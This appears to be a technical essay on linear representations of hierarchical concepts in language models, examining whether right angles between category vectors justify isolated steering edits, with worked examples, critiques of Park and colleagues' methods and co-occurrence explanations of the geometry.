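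| P(bird) after subtracting that amount | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The difference vector v(bird) − v(animal) always subtracts exactly one animal vector. But the amount needed to keep the total probability of animals unchanged depends on how much of that probability birds already have, because that determines how much adding v(bird) raises the total.

The correction is easy to compute at the final layer, where the model's current probabilities are available, but we have to recompute it for each new token because the context changes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength separately for each prompt, because the peaks in their theorem move with the context. Adjusting the strength of the difference vector would not be enough here, because every positive multiple of it raises P(animal) in the treetops example. The edit therefore needs a second vector whose amount also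 varies. Dual steering, covered in a later section, also adapts its steps to the context.

### From bird to fish

The same reasoning applies to contrasts between sibling categories. Adding v(fish) − v(bird) raises the scores of fish, lowers the scores of birds and leaves all other scores unchanged. The probabilities of other outputs can still change, because each probability depends on all the scores.

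*Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026), a paper on training one model from another, shows that raising one token's score and lowering another's by the same small amount also changes the probability of every unrelated token, in proportion to the difference between the two tokens' probabilities. For example, suppose we raise the score for fish and lower the score for birds. While birds are more likely than fish, birds lose more probability than fish gain, and the rest goes to unrelated words such as "rose" and "chair". Once fish become more likely than birds, those unrelated words lose probability instead.

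Park, Nief and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, an open language model from Google, from plain verb forms towards third-person forms, such as from "maintain" to "maintains". The model was continuing a text about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Adding a fixed vector made third-person forms more likely relative to plain ones, but along the way a significant amount of probability shifted to the unrelated word "to".

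Adding v(fish) − v(bird) can change the probability of an animal, even though this vector is exactly at right angles to v(animal), as part (b) of Theorem 8 requires. This conflicts with a common description of the theory of category trees. Nava and Wyart write in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that steering between bird and fish should alter the kind of animal but "should not change the probability of being an animal at all". Suppose the lengths are the same as before and v(fish) also has a squared length of 2. If birds have probability 0.30, fish 0.10 and non-animals 0.60 after "By the pond she saw a", adding the vector raises P(animal) from 0.40 to 0.57. If birds have probability 0.39 and fish 0.01 after "On the roof she saw a", adding it lowers P(animal) from 0.40 to 0.17.

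The description is therefore wrong as a claim about probabilities. Definition 3 doesn't support it either, because "animal or not" is neither subordinate to the contrast between birds and fish nor causally separable with it. The mistake doesn't affect Nava and Wyart's own results, which concern where the geometry comes from.

Park and colleagues describe their own results in similarly strong terms. In Theorem 2.5 of their 2023 paper on language and gender, they show that adding a concept's vector leaves certain probabilities for separable concepts constant, each conditional on the output being one of two given words, such as "king" or "roi". But when they restate the theorem in words, they drop the condition and say that the vector does not change the probability of off-target concepts.

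The condition matters even for concepts that can vary independently. Suppose that after some text, a model gives "king" a probability of 0.4, "queen" 0.1, "roi" 0.1 and "reine" 0.4, so P(French) is 0.5. An edit that multiplies the odds of female over male by four leaves the odds of "king" over "roi" at 4 to 1 and of "queen" over "reine" at 1 to 4, as the theorem requires. But P(French) rises to 0.68, because the female word had a larger share of the probability in French than in English. P(French) would stay the same if both languages had the same split between male and female words.

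Theorem 2.5 compares two tokens at a time, so it is compatible with Taimeskhanov and colleagues' finding that steering can change the total probability of off-target concepts, which they calculate by adding up the probabilities of all of a concept's tokens. They say their finding "slightly disagrees" with the theorem, which they take to predict that this total stays constant, and they suspect that their different definition of a concept's probability is part of the reason. That difference is enough to explain the apparent disagreement. They also warn that experiments which count how often a concept appears in sampled text can miss such changes. If the concept's tokens are very unlikely, their probability can increase several times over before any of them appears in a sample.

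### What the right angle does protect

Adding the difference vector v(bird) − v(animal) does not change ℓ·v(animal), because the difference vector is perpendicular to v(animal). In the six-token vocabulary, v(animal) is the average of the animals' token vectors, so ℓ·v(animal) is the unweighted average of the animals' scores. The edit raises half of these scores by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, so their average does not change.

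But a plain average counts every animal word equally, however unlikely the word is in the context. In the barn example, the birds' higher scores fully offset the other animals' lower scores in the average, but offset very little of the drop in their probability, because birds had only 0.01 of the probability.

There is another vector for which a right angle does protect P(animal). Take the average of all token vectors, weighting each by its probability in the current context:

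m(ℓ) = Σ P(y | ℓ) g(y).

Park, Nief and colleagues use this expected token vector as a second set of coordinates for the model's output. By Theorem 4, v(animal)·g(y) is |v(animal)|² for animals and zero for everything else, so

v(animal)·m(ℓ) = |v(animal)|² · P(animal | ℓ).

P(animal) therefore stays exactly the same if an edit moves m(ℓ) at right angles to v(animal). But steering normally adds a vector to ℓ, which generally moves m(ℓ) in a different direction. For a small step, m(ℓ) moves by the added vector multiplied by the covariance matrix of the token vectors under the model's current probabilities. This matrix is different in every context, and adding a vector at right angles to v(animal) generally moves m(ℓ) in a direction that is not at right angles to it.

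Whitening makes the covariance matrix the identity only when every token in the vocabulary has equal weight. The identity matrix leaves directions unchanged, so hierarchical orthogonality would keep P(animal) constant for small steps in a context where the model assigns all tokens the same probability. Models rarely assign such uniform probabilities in text that someone would want to steer. Even in a uniform context, P(animal) stays constant only for small steps. If birds and other animals each start at 0.20, P(animal) doesn't change at first, but it rises from 0.40 to 0.51 after we add the whole difference vector.

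### The case for the conditional edit

"Bird" minus "animal" is still a well-defined edit. It multiplies the odds of birds against other animals by the same factor in every context. Adding it twice multiplies the odds by the square of that factor, and subtracting it undoes the edit. A user can therefore predict the new share of birds among animals from the old one. Predicting the new P(animal) from the old one also requires knowing how it was split between birds and other animals in that context. For concepts that a linear probe can measure, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly derives that steering adds a term to the log-odds that is proportional to the steering strength and does not depend on the starting vector.

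The conditional edit is also often the one people want. If an application lets the model choose only from a list of animals, P(animal) is always one, so the conditional edit is also an isolated edit. Much the same is true when something else has already determined the broader category. In the polite-refusal example, a separate filter might determine whether the chatbot refuses, so that the steering vector affects only the wording. Similarly, in the sparse autoencoder from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, the "dog" feature represents the broader category and the breed features only distinguish between breeds.

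The conditional edit is a poor choice when the broader category is still undecided and its frequency matters, as in the barn example. The same is true whenever a chatbot with no separate filter might refuse a request. If polite refusals are a small share of its refusals, adding the vector "polite refusal" minus "refusal" could make it refuse less often.

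## Measured angles, and whether chance explains them

Part (a) of Theorem 8 predicts that v(bird) − v(animal) is at right angles to v(animal). Park and colleagues tested this on hundreds of categories in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and LLaMA-3-8B, a larger one from Meta. They measured each angle by its cosine, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 0 means a right angle, 1 means the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions. The cosines were close to 0, as predicted. Critics then found similar results with lists of unrelated words, so it was unclear whether the right angles had anything to do with meaning.

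### From word lists to vectors

The categories come from WordNet, which groups English words into sets of synonyms and places each set below broader ones. Park and colleagues gave each set its own words plus the words of every set below it, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". They added plurals, verb tenses, and capitalised and lower-case forms. They kept the sets that had at least 50 words among Gemma's 256,000 tokens, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. WordNet's categories sometimes differ from everyday ones, as with "chordate" and "invertebrate", which are among the subcategories of "animal".

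Theorem 4 requires a direction along which all members of a category have the same high score. To find one, Park and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups of points. Let μ be the average of the members' whitened token vectors, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which describes how the members vary around that average. The estimated category vector is

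v = (u·μ) u, with u = Σ†μ / |Σ†μ|,

where Σ† is the pseudo-inverse of Σ, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when the inverse does not.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, the members' average is μ = (2, 2), and their variance is 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, with no correlation. Then Σ†μ is (2, 0.5), and v is about (2.35, 0.59). The first coordinate of v is larger because the members vary less in that coordinate. If the variance were the same in every direction, v would equal μ.

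Most of the word lists have far fewer words than Gemma has dimensions (2,048), so they cannot determine a full covariance matrix. Park and colleagues therefore used the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which pulls the estimated covariance towards equal variance in all directions. They also tried using μ itself as the category vector, but the members' scores then varied more.

### What the measurements found

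For each category, Park and colleagues estimated the vector v from 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. They divided each word's dot product with v by the squared length of v. By Theorem 4, the result should be 1 for members of the category and 0 for all other words. For most categories, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors, so that each word received another word's vector, the average for held-out members also dropped to about 0.

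Some of this agreement is built into the method. The words used for estimation always average exactly 1 because the formula sets the length of v that way. In the two-dimensional example, v·μ and |v|² are both about 5.88. Random words average about 0 because whitening subtracts the average token vector. But the formula doesn't force the held-out members to average 1, so their result is evidence that the words of a category share a direction.

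To test for right angles, the researchers plotted the cosine between the vector for each category's parent in the WordNet tree and the difference vector, child minus parent. The cosines stayed near 0 across the noun categories. Results were similar for the verb categories, for LLaMA-3-8B, and for part (d) of the theorem, which concerns successive steps down the tree.

The vectors of sibling categories, such as "bird" and "mammal", also tended to point in similar directions, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. Park and colleagues say their theory predicts this because both vectors contain v(animal). But vectors that share a component need not point in similar directions. In the six-token vocabulary of robins, owls and roses, the vectors for "bird" and "dog" both contain v(animal) but are exactly perpendicular, because the parts specific to each point away from each other and offset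 the similarity created by the shared part.

The similarity between siblings conflicts with an exact reading of Theorem 4, under which every mammal word has a dot product of zero with v(bird). If v(mammal) is close to the average of the mammal words' vectors, its dot product with v(bird) should also be close to zero. A clearly positive cosine is good evidence that Gemma's token vectors reflect meaning, but it also means that adding a subcategory's vector raises the scores of its siblings. Adding v(bird), for example, raises the scores of mammals too.

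### The argument from high dimension

The six-token example comes from *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong post by Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq, Euan Ong, Neeraj Kayal and Nandi Schoots. The post also appeared in the 2025 blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The abstract there calls the results on right angles and polytopes "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

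Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on two new sets of categories generated with ChatGPT. One set grouped emotion words under headings such as joy, sadness and anger. The other had five nonsense categories, each containing roughly a hundred unrelated words. One of these categories began "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus", "submarine". They also replaced Gemma's trained token vectors with random ones. All of these tests produced plots much like those for animals.

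Their main explanation is that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions this is about 0.022, so a typical pair is within a degree or two of a right angle. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) shows that even in an exponentially large set of random vectors, all pairs are nearly perpendicular with high probability. Whitening adds to the effect by scaling down the directions in which many token vectors vary together.

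The plots look alike for another reason. A hundred token vectors in 2,048 dimensions will normally have some direction along which they all have exactly the same score, whatever the words mean. The animal plots showed the same words that the researchers had used to estimate the vectors, and the nonsense plots used the same code, so neat clusters of members are expected in both. A reader's comment under the post adds that the code itself seems to set the second axis of these plots at right angles to the first.

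The polytopes are even weaker evidence, because three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost never do. Kiho Park replied in a LessWrong comment that the theory makes a stronger prediction, that the words of each category gather at the corners of the polytope, but acknowledged that the words in Gemma are somewhat dispersed.

The emotion plots led to a separate dispute. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but the joy words had scores near zero along the sadness direction. Park objected that they had not estimated a vector for joy. Park estimated one from their word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, ten times the standard deviation for random directions. The post had described sadness and "sadness minus joy" as perpendicular, but their cosine was 0.68. A later version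 of the post refers to individual joy words instead of a joy vector.

Theorem 4 predicts scores near zero for joy words. The theory doesn't include opposites, so a joy word is just another word outside the sadness category, like "chair". The cosine of 0.22 departs slightly from this prediction, in the direction of similarity. Together with the 0.68, it implies that adding the sadness vector would raise the average joy word's score about a fifth as much as the average sadness word's. This makes sense, because words for both emotions become more likely after "When the letter came, she felt".

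### Bleggs and rubes

Whitening can make all token vectors perpendicular if a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this case with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length one. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". The categories are meaningless, so any right angles between their vectors must come from which tokens belong to which set.

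The post represents each category by the sum of its token vectors and concludes that the first three parts of Theorem 8 hold. The table shows a check of this conclusion and the same calculation with averages instead of sums.

| | Sum of members | Average of members |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of v(blegg) | 3 | 1/3 |
| Dot product of v(blegg) with each blegg token | 1 | 1/3 |
| Part (a): v(blegg)·(v(lant) − v(blegg)) | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
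| Part (b): v(blegg)·(v(lant) − v(nant)) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| Part (c): (v(blegg) − v(rube))·(v(lant) − v(nant)) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |

As in the earlier example with robins and owls, only averages have the length that Definition 5 requires. With sums, part (a) fails by a wide margin, since the angle is about 145 degrees. Part (b) works for sums only because there is one lant and one nant. With two lants, the dot product would be 2 − 1 = 1.

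The mistake is easy to correct, and the corrected example supports the post's argument better than the original did. It shows right angles between meaningless categories in a vocabulary with no structure.

Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues expect the relations to hold approximately anyway, with errors of around 1/√2048. They think the measured cosines would have to be clearly smaller than that to count as evidence for the theory.

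### Random parents

In June 2024, Park and colleagues released the first version of the paper, which showed the right angles as a heatmap of cosines without any baseline. Park agreed with the critics that the experiments had lacked sufficient baselines, and the published version contains several.

In one test, the researchers replaced each category's true parent with a randomly chosen category. They subtracted the random parent's vector from the child's vector and measured the cosine between the result and the random parent's vector. This cosine was far from 0, so they concluded that high dimension alone did not explain the right angles.

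But any two unrelated vectors would give this result, whether or not they came from a language model. Subtracting one from the other leaves a difference that points partly away from the vector subtracted. Suppose v(bird) and v(furniture) are perpendicular and both have length L. The dot product of v(furniture) with v(bird) − v(furniture) is 0 − L². The difference vector has length √2·L, so the cosine between it and v(furniture) is −L²/(√2·L·L) = −1/√2, or about −0.71. If v(furniture) were half as long as v(bird), the cosine would be about −0.45.

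The control rules out the simplest version of the critique. If chance made all category vectors nearly perpendicular, v(animal) and v(bird) would be nearly perpendicular too. Part (a) would then fail as it does for furniture, because it requires v(animal)·v(bird) to equal |v(animal)|², which is positive. However, every bird word is also in the list for "animal", and the blegg example shows that this kind of overlap can be enough to satisfy part (a).

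### Shuffled vectors and split samples

Shuffling the token vectors tests for the effect of shared words. It removes the connection between a word's vector and its meaning but keeps every bird word on the animal list. When Park and colleagues estimated the category vectors from the full lists, the cosines stayed near 0 even with shuffled vectors. The right angles found with full lists are therefore not evidence of anything semantic, and this part of the critique is correct.

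They next drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so some words in the bird sample were missing from the animal sample. The cosines then moved to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 with the true vectors.

The figure of −0.2 follows from the sample sizes. Suppose there are 100 animal words, 40 of them birds, and the shuffled token vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length one. For simplicity, let each category vector be the average of its sample.

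- The animal sample has 70 words, so |v(animal)|² = 1/70, or about 0.0143.
- The bird sample has 28 words, and on average 70% of them, or 19.6, are also in the animal sample. So v(animal)·v(bird) = 19.6/(70 × 28) = 0.0100.
- The dot product of v(animal) with the difference vector is 0.0100 − 0.0143 = −0.0043.
- The vectors have lengths of about 0.120 and 0.173, so the cosine is about −0.21.

The dot product falls short by 30% because 30% of the sampled birds are missing from the animal sample, and a missing word's vector is perpendicular to everything in that sample. In the real model, the missing birds still have about the same dot product with v(animal) as the other animals, because their vectors resemble those of the words in the sample. A cosine near 0 therefore confirms that a vector estimated from some animal words also fits the others, which the held-out words had already shown. This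 is a useful check but adds little independent evidence for the theory.

Chance does not explain this result. Shuffled vectors fail the test even though they have the same dimension and the same overlaps between lists. The random token vectors in the critics' experiments should fail it too, since nothing would make the vector for a word missing from the sample resemble the vectors for the words in it.

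There are still two reasons for caution. First, the word lists include several forms of the same word. If "dogs" is in the sample and "dog" is not, "dog" will score well as long as the model represents the two forms similarly. This would make the test easier than it looks, unless the researchers kept all forms of a word together when they drew the samples. Second, Gemma's vocabulary contains much more than English nouns. A vector for "animal" may partly be a vector for "English noun", and a bird name left out of the sample would then score fairly well just for being a noun. Shuffling vectors among the nouns only would be a stricter control. The similarity between siblings suggests that being nouns doesn't fully explain the result, because that similarity follows the distances in WordNet's tree, and most of the noun categories in that tree have nothing in common except being nouns.

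The meaning that remains after these controls also does not have to come from a mechanism for representing categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* found the same pattern in vectors built only from how often words appear near each other (see the next section).

### Steering between opposites

Golechha and colleagues also conclude that if whitening makes opposite concepts look perpendicular, it "makes steering both ways impossible". They have in mind a single direction for mood, where moving one way makes the text happier and the other way makes it sadder.

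Whitening cannot make any edit impossible, because any shift of the context vector that was available before whitening is still available afterwards.

Steering both ways is also easy with perpendicular vectors. Suppose v(joy) and v(sadness) satisfy Theorem 4 and each has a squared length of 2. Adding v(joy) − v(sadness) raises the scores of joy words by 2 and lowers those of sadness words by 2. Subtracting it does the opposite. The results below assume that joy words start with a total probability of 0.20, sadness words with 0.20, and all other words with 0.60.

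| | Joy words | Sadness words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Add v(joy) − v(sadness) | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Subtract v(joy) − v(sadness) | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Subtract v(sadness) only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.73 |

The last row partly supports the objection. Subtracting the sadness vector makes sadness rarer, but it does not make the text joyful. The lost probability spreads across all other words in proportion to what they already had, so joy gains only 0.04. A researcher who has a vector for only one of two opposites therefore cannot produce the other by reversing that vector. This would work if the two vectors pointed in opposite directions, but then using the sadness vector to make sadness rarer would also promote joy. Which is preferable depends on the application, since a developer may want a chatbot to sound less gloomy without sounding delighted.

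The difference vector v(bird) − v(animal) likewise works in both directions, even though it is perpendicular to v(animal).

### From angles to edits

We can translate a measured cosine into a prediction about an edit. Assume that v(bird) is close to the average of the bird words' token vectors. Adding v(animal) to the context vector then raises the average score of the bird words by about v(animal)·v(bird), and that of all animal words by |v(animal)|². The ratio of these two increases is

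1 + cos θ · |v(bird) − v(animal)| / |v(animal)|,

where θ is the angle between v(animal) and the difference vector. If the two vectors are equally long and the cosine is −0.02, birds gain 98% as much as the average animal. At a cosine of −0.2 they gain 80%. The cosines near 0 in Gemma therefore support the claim that adding "animal" treats birds and other animals about equally, which is what Definition 3 demands of the animal vector.

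This describes averages over word lists. If v(animal) raised the score of "robin" a lot and that of "penguin" only a little, the average for birds could still be right. The angle would look perfect, but the edit would change the odds of "robin" relative to "penguin". The spread of the held-out words' scores tests for this better than the angle does, and Park and colleagues' plots show that the spread is not zero.

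The angle is less useful for predicting the effect of adding the difference vector, which is the edit in question. As the barn example showed, this edit can change P(animal) a lot even when the angle is exactly 90 degrees. Measuring the angle more precisely would not help to predict this change, because the change differs from text to text while the angle between two fixed vectors stays the same.

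The right angles also depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with token vectors that were centred but not whitened, the cosines were no longer close to 0. They see this as support for the whitened inner product, which is reasonable if the aim is to find coordinates in which the tree has a simple shape. But whitening does not change how an edit affects the output, so a right angle that appears only after whitening cannot determine that effect.

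Finally, these measurements cover a narrow range of concepts. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that the method works only for concepts whose words are single tokens, and only with the token vectors at the model's output. For example, it cannot place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player" because the name takes more than one token.

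## Corpus statistics, inner layers and other models as sources of the same geometry

The right angles in Gemma passed one test that shuffled vectors failed, so they depend in some way on what words mean or how people use them. In the theory of category trees, they follow from the requirement that each concept vector should change one concept alone. A simpler explanation may be that words for related things tend to appear in the same passages, and a model could learn the shape of the category tree from this without having any separate control for "animal" or "bird".

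*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, May 2026) turns this idea into a theory. The theory starts from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on which words appear near it. Word2vec does not generate text that anyone would steer, so if its vectors show the same pattern, steering is not needed to explain the pattern.

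### From word counts to vectors

Let P_i be the frequency of word i in a corpus and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The theory starts from a matrix that measures the departure from this:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)).

An entry in this matrix is zero if two words appear together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. All entries lie between −2 and 2. Nava and Wyart rely on an earlier result that training a close variant of word2vec amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match this matrix as closely as possible. This lets them translate statements about word counts into statements about the vectors' lengths and angles.

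They assume that, apart from random fluctuations, M_ij depends only on d, the number of steps between the two words in the WordNet tree, so M_ij = f(d). For example, "bird" is one step from "animal" and two steps from "fish". They also assume that f is positive and decreases as d grows.

To check this, they took the English Wikipedia of November 2023, kept only words that WordNet lists as nouns, and counted pairs up to 16 places apart, with more weight for closer pairs. The average entry fell roughly exponentially with distance. The fitted curve, which they also applied to a small tree of organisms, is

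f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 · d).

Each additional step therefore multiplies the value by about 0.29. The last column of the table converts the curve back into frequencies.

| Steps apart | Example | f(d) | Joint frequency relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 |

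These are averages over many pairs, and single pairs can be far off. "Bird" and "nest" are distant in WordNet, but people presumably often mention them together. The theory treats such cases as noise. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. It presents a related theory that covers concepts such as the months of the year, and finds that the geometry survives large disturbances of the co-occurrence counts because many words determine it together.

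### Why broad distinctions come first

The theory's main result is about the eigenvectors of M, which give the main components of the word vectors. An eigenvector assigns each word a number, and applying M multiplies all these numbers by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. A component with a larger eigenvalue accounts for more of the word vectors' total squared length.

An example tree has "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, "bird" and "fish" under "animal", and "flower" and "tree" under "plant". Multiplying by M replaces each word's number with a weighted sum of all seven numbers, where the number for a word d steps away has weight f(d).

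The vector with 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for every other word is an eigenvector of the matrix. Each of the other words is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so their contributions cancel and its entry stays at 0 after multiplication by the matrix. The entry for "bird" becomes f(0) − f(2), and the entry for "fish" becomes the negative of that. Multiplication therefore only scales the vector, and the eigenvalue is 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80. The same holds for "flower" and "tree".

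Another pattern gives "animal", "bird" and "fish" positive numbers, and "plant", "flower" and "tree" the matching negative ones. "Organism" is equally far from both branches and stays at 0, and the other words keep the mirror-image form, so an eigenvector of this kind exists too. If only "animal" and "plant" had non-zero numbers, the pattern's strength would again be f(0) − f(2), or 1.80. Including the words below them increases it, because words in the same branch are closer to each other than to words in the other branch. The best combination has an eigenvalue of 2.71, so the split between animals and plants comes before the split between birds and fish.

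The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 3.47, does not split the items into groups. All entries of M are positive, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem this eigenvector has the same sign everywhere. Nava and Wyart prove this order, from no split to broad splits to fine ones, for binary trees of any depth and for trees with any fixed number of branches at each node. WordNet's branches are irregular, so the proof describes them only approximately.

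### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

In the organism tree, the components matched the predictions for both the vectors computed from the Wikipedia counts and the token vectors of Gemma-2B. One component had nearly the same value for all words at a given level, the next separated animals from plants, and later ones separated finer categories, such as birds from fish.

To check that the result didn't depend on the choice of tree, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 binary trees of 15 words under each of 21 starting words, including "organism" and "cognition". For each tree, they compared the space spanned by the leading predicted components with the space spanned by the measured ones. The overlap was well above what they got after shuffling words across the vocabulary. It was also higher than in a stricter baseline that kept a tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions in the tree.

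The result for Gemma also held without whitening, but the right angles that Park and colleagues found did not. The order of the splits therefore seems more robust than the right angles.

Word2vec is trained differently from a language model that predicts the next token, and Nava and Wyart leave open whether their proof extends to transformers. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) partly connects the two settings. It reports that a two-layer transformer learned broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, and it derives this order from the statistics of the training text.

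### Near-right angles from the fitted curve

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' angle measurement on vectors built from the fitted curve. The difference vectors were again nearly at right angles to the category vectors, but the cosines varied more than in Gemma. The curve takes WordNet distances and returns dot products, so the tree was part of the input. The experiment therefore shows that a steady decline in dot products with distance is enough to produce the pattern, but not that noisy raw counts would produce it equally well.

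For example, suppose the "animal" list contains 100 kinds of bird and 100 kinds of fish. Two birds are two steps apart, and a bird and a fish are four steps apart. As in Park and colleagues' control, we draw a separate 70% sample of words for each category. For simplicity, each category's vector is the average of its sample.

| | Fitted curve | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of v(animal) | 0.103 | 0.014 |
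| v(animal)·v(bird) | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| Cosine between v(animal) and v(bird) − v(animal) | −0.04 | −0.24 |

The last column assumes that words have no similarity to each other, as after shuffling. Word statistics can therefore reproduce the contrast between true and shuffled vectors, which was the best evidence that the right angles in Gemma reflect meaning. The angles reflect meaning only in the sense that related words appear together.

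The underlying reason is symmetry. If v(animal) is the average of v(bird) and v(fish), then

v(animal)·(v(bird) − v(animal)) = ¼ (|v(bird)|² − |v(fish)|²),

which is zero whenever the two subcategory vectors have the same length. In a tree where similarity depends only on distance, matching branches have vectors of the same length.

Under the co-occurrence account, the vectors for "bird" and "fish" should resemble each other a little because f is positive at every distance. Sibling categories in Gemma do resemble each other, which does not fit an exact reading of Theorem 4.

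### A tree in raw images

Part of a category tree can be present even before training. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, studied CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They tested whether each category is more similar to its own subcategories than to concepts on other branches, and counted how many of those concepts broke this order.

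| Image vectors | Violations | Violations with the tree shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained image encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP | 3.0% | 32.9% |

The vectors for text acquired the order only through training. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how people write captions. A photo of a labrador may be captioned "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so training pulls the vector for "dog" towards the average of the vectors for photos of all kinds of dog. Their measure tests the order of similarities, not right angles, but their explanation implies that a category vector lies close to the average of its subcategories, which is the condition the symmetry argument needs.

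### Observations in inner layers

Shang, Tang and colleagues provide evidence from inside the network in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (September 2026). They examined 25 image models and 19 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families. Their concepts were classes from ImageNet-22K, a large collection of labelled images, and the tree came from WordNet. They computed each concept's vector by averaging the whitened activations over its members. As a control, they replaced the category with a random unrelated concept.

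| Mean cosine | True category | Random concept |
|---|---|---|
| Subcategory and category | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Difference vector and category | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Difference vectors of two siblings | −0.30 | 0.73 |

The pattern for true categories held at every layer. Shang and colleagues plotted individual pairs for four models, including Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. In all four, the cosines between the difference vector and the category vector were spread symmetrically around zero.

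The control is weak for the same reason as Park and colleagues' random parents. More seriously, averaging alone could produce the main results. If a category vector is the average of its k subcategory vectors, the difference vectors add up to zero. Their dot products with the category vector then average zero, and if the difference vectors are equally long, the cosines between them average −1/(k − 1). With four subcategories, this would be −0.33, close to the measured −0.30.

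Shang and colleagues do not specify whether a category's members include those of its subcategories, and they report no control for this. If the category does include those members, the right angles would appear at every layer of any network, trained or not. The figure of 0.72 is more informative, because the average of four unrelated vectors of equal length has a cosine of only 0.5 with each of them. Subcategories of the same category must therefore resemble each other.

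Other studies of inner layers suggest that the tree structure is present but less clear. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B single concept names, such as "Sea Turtle", and examined each model's middle layer. The predicted components were still detectable but "much weaker" than in the token vectors.

Sakata and colleagues studied four Llama and Qwen models with trees of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, including names that span several tokens. They fitted a linear map from the inner vector of an item, such as "Osaka", to that of its category, "Japan", and used it to compute a direction for each category. They then tested the directions on branches left out of the fitting. For places, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. The directions identified the right category in 53% to 98% of cases, depending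 on the model and the kind of tree.

Simple averages of a category's members did worse than the fitted map. In Llama 3.1 8B, they identified the right organism category 44% of the time, compared with 72% for the map. The map worked best when restricted to about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions. These results show that a linear readout can recover categories in inner layers, but they don't test hierarchical orthogonality.

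### Agreement between models

Shang and colleagues also compared difference vectors across models, such as "dog" minus "cat" in Llama and in Gemma. They first rotated one model's space to match the other's, fitting the rotation on a separate set of concepts. The differences then had an average cosine of 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between image models and 0.49 between an image model and a language model. For untrained networks, it was near zero.

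Shared word statistics could explain much of the agreement between language models, which were trained on overlapping web text. They are a less obvious explanation for the agreement with image models. In a related comparison of individual images and their captions, Llama's representations aligned with those of DINO, an image model trained without captions, about as well as with those of CLIP. The regularities that Nguyen and colleagues found in raw pixels may partly explain the agreement with image models.

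Simple word counts do not explain everything that language models share, either. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared how 23 language models and two older sets of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe, arrange the same words. The language models' arrangements were much more similar to each other than to those of the older vectors, and the gap widened in later layers. Changing the context also moved each word's inner vector in its own direction. The paper did not test category trees, but this finding suggests that a "bird" vector computed from one kind of sentence may fit another kind less well.

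### What this means for an edit

Vectors built from a curve of word distances, without a model, have nearly the same angles as a model's vectors. A right angle between "animal" and "bird" minus "animal" therefore doesn't show that a model controls the category and the kind of animal separately, which removes one possible argument for isolated edits. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

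Steering can still work, because at the final layer the effect of an edit depends on where the token vectors are, not on how they got there. In a model whose token vectors followed the fitted curve, with the 100 birds and 100 fish above, adding v(bird) − v(animal) would raise the average bird's score by 0.085 and lower the average fish's score by the same amount. The score of "rose" wouldn't change, because it is equally far from birds and fish. These are the score changes of a conditional edit, so the effect on P(animal) would again depend on the text.

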